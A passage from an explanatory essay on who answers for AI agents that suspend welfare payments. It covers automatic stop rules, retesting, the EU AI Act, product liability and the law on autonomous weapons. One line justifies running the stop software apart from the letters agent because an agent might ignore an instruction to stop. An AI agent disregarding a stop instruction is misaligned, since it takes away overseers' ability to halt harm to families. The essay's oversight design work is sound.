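| Suspensions by surname | Whether families with common names lose more payments |
| Changes to models, rules and thresholds | A change that nobody has explained to her |
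| Review times | Whether caseworkers are hurrying |
| Complaints and repayments | How long families wait to get their money back |

If 2 per cent of suspensions are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of containing no mistakes (0.98 to the power of 50), and a sample of 150 has about a 5 per cent chance. Rechecking 150 files at 15 minutes each takes 37.5 hours, so the office needs roughly one full-time person to do it. That person works for the auditor, because caseworkers should not check their own decisions.

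The owner can't watch the agents all day, so some events stop the letters automatically until she or her deputy restarts them:

- The caseworkers reverse five flags in one day for the same reason.
- The agents flag more than 256 payments in a day, which is the most that eight caseworkers can properly review.
- Someone changes a model, rule or threshold without her approval.
- The weekly recheck finds more than three wrong suspensions.
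- Neither she nor her deputy is reachable before the evening's letters go out.

The software that enforces these stops runs separately from the letters agent, because an agent that ignores its other instructions might also ignore one to stop.

### Running the tests again

The auditor reruns the 100 pairs of files that the office failed before, in which two people had similar names but different dates of birth. The office now does very well, but partly because the owner knew these cases when she chose the new rule. The auditor therefore prepares 100 new pairs in which the two people also share a date of birth.

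The records agent adds the wrong wages to all 100 new files, and the scoring agent flags 86 of them. The caseworkers have more time than before and reverse 71 of these flags. The office therefore pays 85 of the 100 families, but the council requires at least 95.

The owner stops all suspensions that rely on wage records and asks the integrator to compare addresses as well. When the auditor repeats the tests, the office passes:

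| Test | Council's minimum | Original office | After the first changes | With the address check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops payments to families with undeclared wages of their own | 80 of 100 | 94 | 85 | 81 |
| Pays families whose files contain wages of someone with another date of birth | 95 of 100 | 19 | 100 | 100 |
| Pays families whose files contain wages of someone with the same date of birth | 95 of 100 | Not tested | 85 | 98 |

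The address check also makes the office miss more undeclared wages, because the registers still list old addresses for some people who have moved. The office is now just above the minimum of 80. Another rule like this might protect a few more families but push the office below it, so the owner would have to discuss the trade-off with the council.

The auditor also tests the automatic stop, using the version of the software from before the address check was added. On a day when the letters are secretly blocked, 43 of the 240 flags concern families who share a date of birth with somebody else. The eight caseworkers review about 30 files an hour between them, so they reverse four or five of these flags each hour. The fifth reversal comes early in the second hour and stops the letters long before the evening. By then, most of the caseworkers have seen at most one such file.

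For the tracing test, the auditor asks the owner to predict the result of each tracking test before she sees it. The owner expects the office to pay at least 95 of the families who share a date of birth with someone else, but it pays at least ten fewer. She then deserves a 0 for her understanding of what the agents and reviewers can do, as the director did. By the next day she can explain the error, and her prediction for the test with the address check is close.

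Her scores on the four questions are then:

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does she know which cases the office should not leave to the agents? | 2 | She has listed them and can explain why |
| Does she have an accurate picture of what the agents and reviewers can do? | 1 | She knows the error rates in the tested cases, but not in untested ones |
| Does she have the ability and authority to change or stop the function? | 2 | She has already done both |
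| Does she accept responsibility for the results, and do records link the results to her decisions? | 2 | She signs each change and answers families' complaints |

The owner has no scores of 0, unlike the engineer, the data lead and the director. Her second score could fall to 0 again if the vendor replaces its model, so the auditor repeats the test before the office uses any new version. Every suspension letter now includes her name and telephone number, so a family that has lost its payment can ask her why.

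## What the law requires of developers, users and commanders

The council chose to put one person in charge of payment checks. If the city is in the European Union, no general AI rule required this, at least as of late November 2026. EU law splits the duties for an AI system between the companies that build it and the organization that uses it, and each can divide its share among many people.

### The EU AI Act

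The EU's 2024 AI Act has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. These normally include systems that a public authority uses to decide who qualifies for a benefit or whose benefit to stop, so the benefits office's agents would almost certainly count. The integrator is the "provider" because it develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and the office is the "deployer" because it uses the system. The vendor has separate, lighter duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

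Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. Systems already in use have transitional rules, so the office should check when its own agents will come under the Act.

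Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The files at the benefits office would probably fall short, because a caseworker can't interpret a match correctly if nothing in the file shows that the match is doubtful. The Act is stricter about systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it, so either of them can prevent a mistake.

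Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Caseworkers who get 4.8 minutes for a 15-minute review don't have that support on any sensible reading, though the office might claim to comply because they know the benefit rules and can reverse a flag. The duty is not in force, so courts have not yet settled whether "support" includes time.

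The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think it may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Chris Reed and five student researchers published in July 2026, treats the duty to suspend as absolute. Most of the deployer's other duties require only care, so the office would have to set up proper monitoring but would not have to guarantee that no family is harmed.

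### Changing a system

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a system that somebody else built if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but generally still has to cooperate and share information.

If the office had bought a general writing assistant and used it to decide whose payments to stop, the office would have become the provider, with all the design and testing duties that the integrator has now. Moving the scoring threshold within a range the integrator had planned for would probably not make the office the provider.

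The looser name rule is a harder case. The integrator was already the provider, so the rule could not make it one, but the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act. The integrator could argue that the new rule was routine maintenance. The office could reply that the rule affects accuracy, which the Act requires, because it adds strangers' wages to people's files.

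### Records and duties at the benefits office

High-risk systems must record events automatically, and both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years. These rules would preserve good evidence of what the agents did on the day the family lost its payment, but weaker evidence of the earlier human decisions, such as the choice of threshold.

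| Organization | Main duties under the Act | What they would mean for the lost payment |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Document the model and inform companies that build on it about its abilities and limits | Tell the integrator that the model sometimes confuses similar names |
| Integrator | Assess the system before supplying it, design it for oversight, write instructions for its use, and correct faults | Mark doubtful matches, and check whether the new name rule needs a fresh assessment |
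| Benefits office | Assess the effect on people's rights, assign and support the overseers, monitor the system, and tell people that it is in use | Give caseworkers enough time, and suspend the agents once there are signs that they confuse families |

The family would also have a right to a clear explanation of the main elements of the decision and the agents' role in making it. The office would have to give that explanation, even if it first had to get the facts from the integrator.

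None of these duties puts one person in command. The office could assign each of the three agents a different competent overseer with authority over that agent, while nobody oversaw the three together. The Act regulates AI systems, but the function also includes the savings target and the number of caseworkers. The integrator must document its managers' and staff's responsibilities as part of its quality management, but that document would not cover anyone at the office.

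Reed and colleagues also worry that the Act encourages box-ticking. A regulator can check that a company ran a test and filed the documents without judging whether either made anyone safer. For example, the office could produce four training certificates and a signed oversight policy and still make only 19 of the 100 payments it should have made in the tracking test.

### The argument against putting every duty on the user

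*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* raises a more basic objection to much existing regulation, which holds an organization responsible on the assumption that it knows the risks of its work and can control them. In an AI supply chain, the developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how customers will use it, and the company that adapts the model for those customers doesn't fully understand either the model or its use. Since suppliers often don't pass on what they know, a law that places every duty on the user makes the user liable for things it could neither know about nor control.

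Contracts could require companies in the chain to pass on the missing information, and the owner of payment checks now has such a contract with the integrator. But a customer has to know what to ask for, and Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of AI agents to resist making promises about performance because the agents' behaviour is hard to predict.

Duties on users can also discourage them from looking for problems. The owner's weekly recheck of 150 suspensions produces written evidence of the office's mistakes. An office that checked nothing could more easily claim that it hadn't known about them. A regulator can reduce the temptation not to check by being more lenient with organizations that find and report their own mistakes, as the UK's data protection regulator says it will be.

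The paper proposes allocating responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. British financial regulation offers two models. One requires firms to make sure their outsourcing suppliers disclose developments that could materially affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and give access to relevant data. The other lets the Treasury bring a supplier under direct supervision if its failure could threaten financial stability. But under direct supervision, a supplier with customers in thirty countries could face thirty sets of rules, some of them contradictory.

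The objection is more persuasive against data protection law and British financial rules than against the AI Act, which already puts most of its design duties on providers. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, helped fund the research, though the research proposes more duties for suppliers, which would not obviously benefit the company.

### Why one party should still answer

Reed and colleagues think the user should remain primarily responsible, because the user governs the service in which the AI acts. They cite the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organization that deploys such a system and uses its output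 takes on responsibility for it.

Data protection law supports the regulator's view. It places the main duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and choosing to use an AI agent is such a decision. That view is also practical. The family at the benefits office has never heard of the integrator, and if each organization answered only for its own contribution, the family would have to find out about the name rule, the threshold and the workload before it knew whom to complain to.

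These two positions are compatible if the law separates what the office owes the family from what the companies owe each other. The office can repay the family at once and then recover some of the money from the integrator. The positions conflict more when a regulator wants to punish someone. A large fine on the office for a change the integrator concealed would be hard to justify, unless the office had neglected to ask about changes.

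### Compensation without a culprit

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further than the AI Act in helping people who can't tell which company was at fault. It covers products, including software, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless.

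Three parts of the directive matter most when there are many hands:

- **Joint liability.** If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim all of it from any one of them. That company can then try to recover a share from the others.
- **Disclosure.** Once the injured person has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order a company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
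- **Presumptions.** A court presumes that the product was defective if the company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the injured person shows that they are likely. The company can try to disprove any of these.

Suppose an automated car hits a cyclist, and its camera software and braking software come from different suppliers. The cyclist can sue the carmaker for all her damages and leave the companies to settle responsibility for the software among themselves. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as its manufacturer.

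The directive would probably not help the family at the benefits office, even if the agents were new. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss. It is also aimed at manufacturers and others who supply the product, and the office only uses it.

Data protection law is more promising for the family, because the office stored another person's wages in the family's file. Someone who suffers financial or other damage from a breach of that law can claim compensation. If several organizations are responsible for the same damage, each is liable to the victim for the whole amount. An organization avoids liability only if it proves it was not responsible in any way.

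A criminal court, by contrast, can convict an individual only if it finds that this person did something, or failed to do something they had a duty to do, with the state of mind the offence requires. After the crash in Tempe, Uber could settle with Herzberg's family without anybody deciding which engineer was at fault, whereas the prosecution of Vasquez depended on what she had done. Many countries can also convict companies, but a company's conviction doesn't settle whether any person in it was guilty. Compensation therefore can, and should, come long before an investigator has established who was to blame.

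### Command responsibility in war

The laws of war come closer than the AI Act to requiring somebody in command. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires armed forces to be under a command responsible for its subordinates' conduct. Under the doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law, a court can convict a commander for crimes the commander neither committed nor ordered.

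The Statute of the International Criminal Court sets conditions for holding military commanders responsible for crimes committed by their forces. The commander must have had effective control over the forces, and the crimes must have resulted from a failure to exercise that control properly. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or to report them to the authorities.

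The remaining condition is knowledge. A military commander must have known about the crimes or, in the circumstances at the time, should have known. The Statute requires more for civilian superiors, who must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked instead whether commanders had "reason to know". Its judges required information that would have put the commander on notice, so a commander who had received no warning signs had a better defence than under the Statute.

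A commander's legal responsibility depends as much on real power as on rank. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. They did so partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little a distant commander could do to investigate crimes in another country.

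The doctrine of command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a weapon can't commit one. If a soldier deliberately uses an autonomous weapon against civilians, the commander can be responsible under the doctrine. If the weapon misidentifies a school bus as a military vehicle and no person had a criminal state of mind, there is no subordinate's crime for which the commander could be responsible. The commander may still be directly guilty of launching an unlawful attack, but prosecutors must prove the commander's own intent or knowledge.

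The doctrine also covers little of the supply chain. A contractor's engineers who trained the weapon's software in peacetime are not the commander's subordinates, so their mistakes are not crimes by forces under the commander's control. But a commander who had read the engineers' test reports showing that the weapon confuses buses with military vehicles would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

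### The US directive

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon can revise the directive without Congress, so these requirements may have changed since that version.

The directive requires developers to test systems realistically and make the controls understandable to trained operators. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or prompt for further instructions. People who authorize, direct or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the laws of war. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces start using them. Some systems are exempt, such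 as supervised ones that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

This arrangement covers the whole life of a weapon, but it doesn't ensure that any one of these people understands all of it. The officials who approve a weapon may never meet the commander who uses it. The word "appropriate" also lets the required amount of judgment vary with the circumstances. That is reasonable for a rule that covers both missile defence systems and armed drones, but it makes violations hard to prove.

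### The negotiations in Geneva

International talks on such weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, or GGE on LAWS, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) is the draft as it stood in December 2025.

That draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The people responsible for using a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting its targets, area, operating time and number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. States would have to ensure individual accountability, partly by operating these weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". A chain can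 contain many people, so even this draft did not require one of them to understand and control the whole.

In September 2026 the experts agreed on a weaker text than the draft, which had included a paragraph asking states not to manufacture or acquire weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. According to the UN transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair deleted a disputed paragraph because some states objected to "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria regretted the deletion and noted that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing.

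Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has a reason to emphasise what the text lost. But these losses matter for the problem of many hands, because if the text refers less to the people who design a weapon, more of the burden falls on those who use it. Reed and colleagues find the same fault in civilian regulation. The text still requires control and human judgment, and the chair said it contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

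### What the review conference decided

At the Convention's review conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, the experts received a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

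The number of states in favour of binding rules depends on what exactly they are asked to support. In September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on a binding agreement, by Human Rights Watch's count. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, says around 100 states support introducing binding rules fairly soon. According to the Red Cross, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call in October to negotiate an instrument. None of these majorities could decide the matter in Geneva, where a single member can block consensus.

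Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations on a binding agreement before the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to the conference transcript, Austria argued that states need legal clarity and that many different national interpretations could undermine international law. South Africa said that, after more than ten years of discussion, it would be hard to justify more of the same. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, wants a binding agreement to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

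Russia, the United States and Israel opposed the move to binding rules. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also claimed that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply. According to another UN transcript, Turkey said that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control.

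The opponents are right that the law already covers autonomous weapons. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever weapon they use. But existing law does not specify who must understand the weapon's limits or how that knowledge should get from the developer to the commander. A treaty could specify both. The December 2025 draft only began to do so, with its provisions on testing, instructions and training. France, which was open to negotiations, listed how to put accountability into practice among the subjects that the September text had left for the experts to work out.
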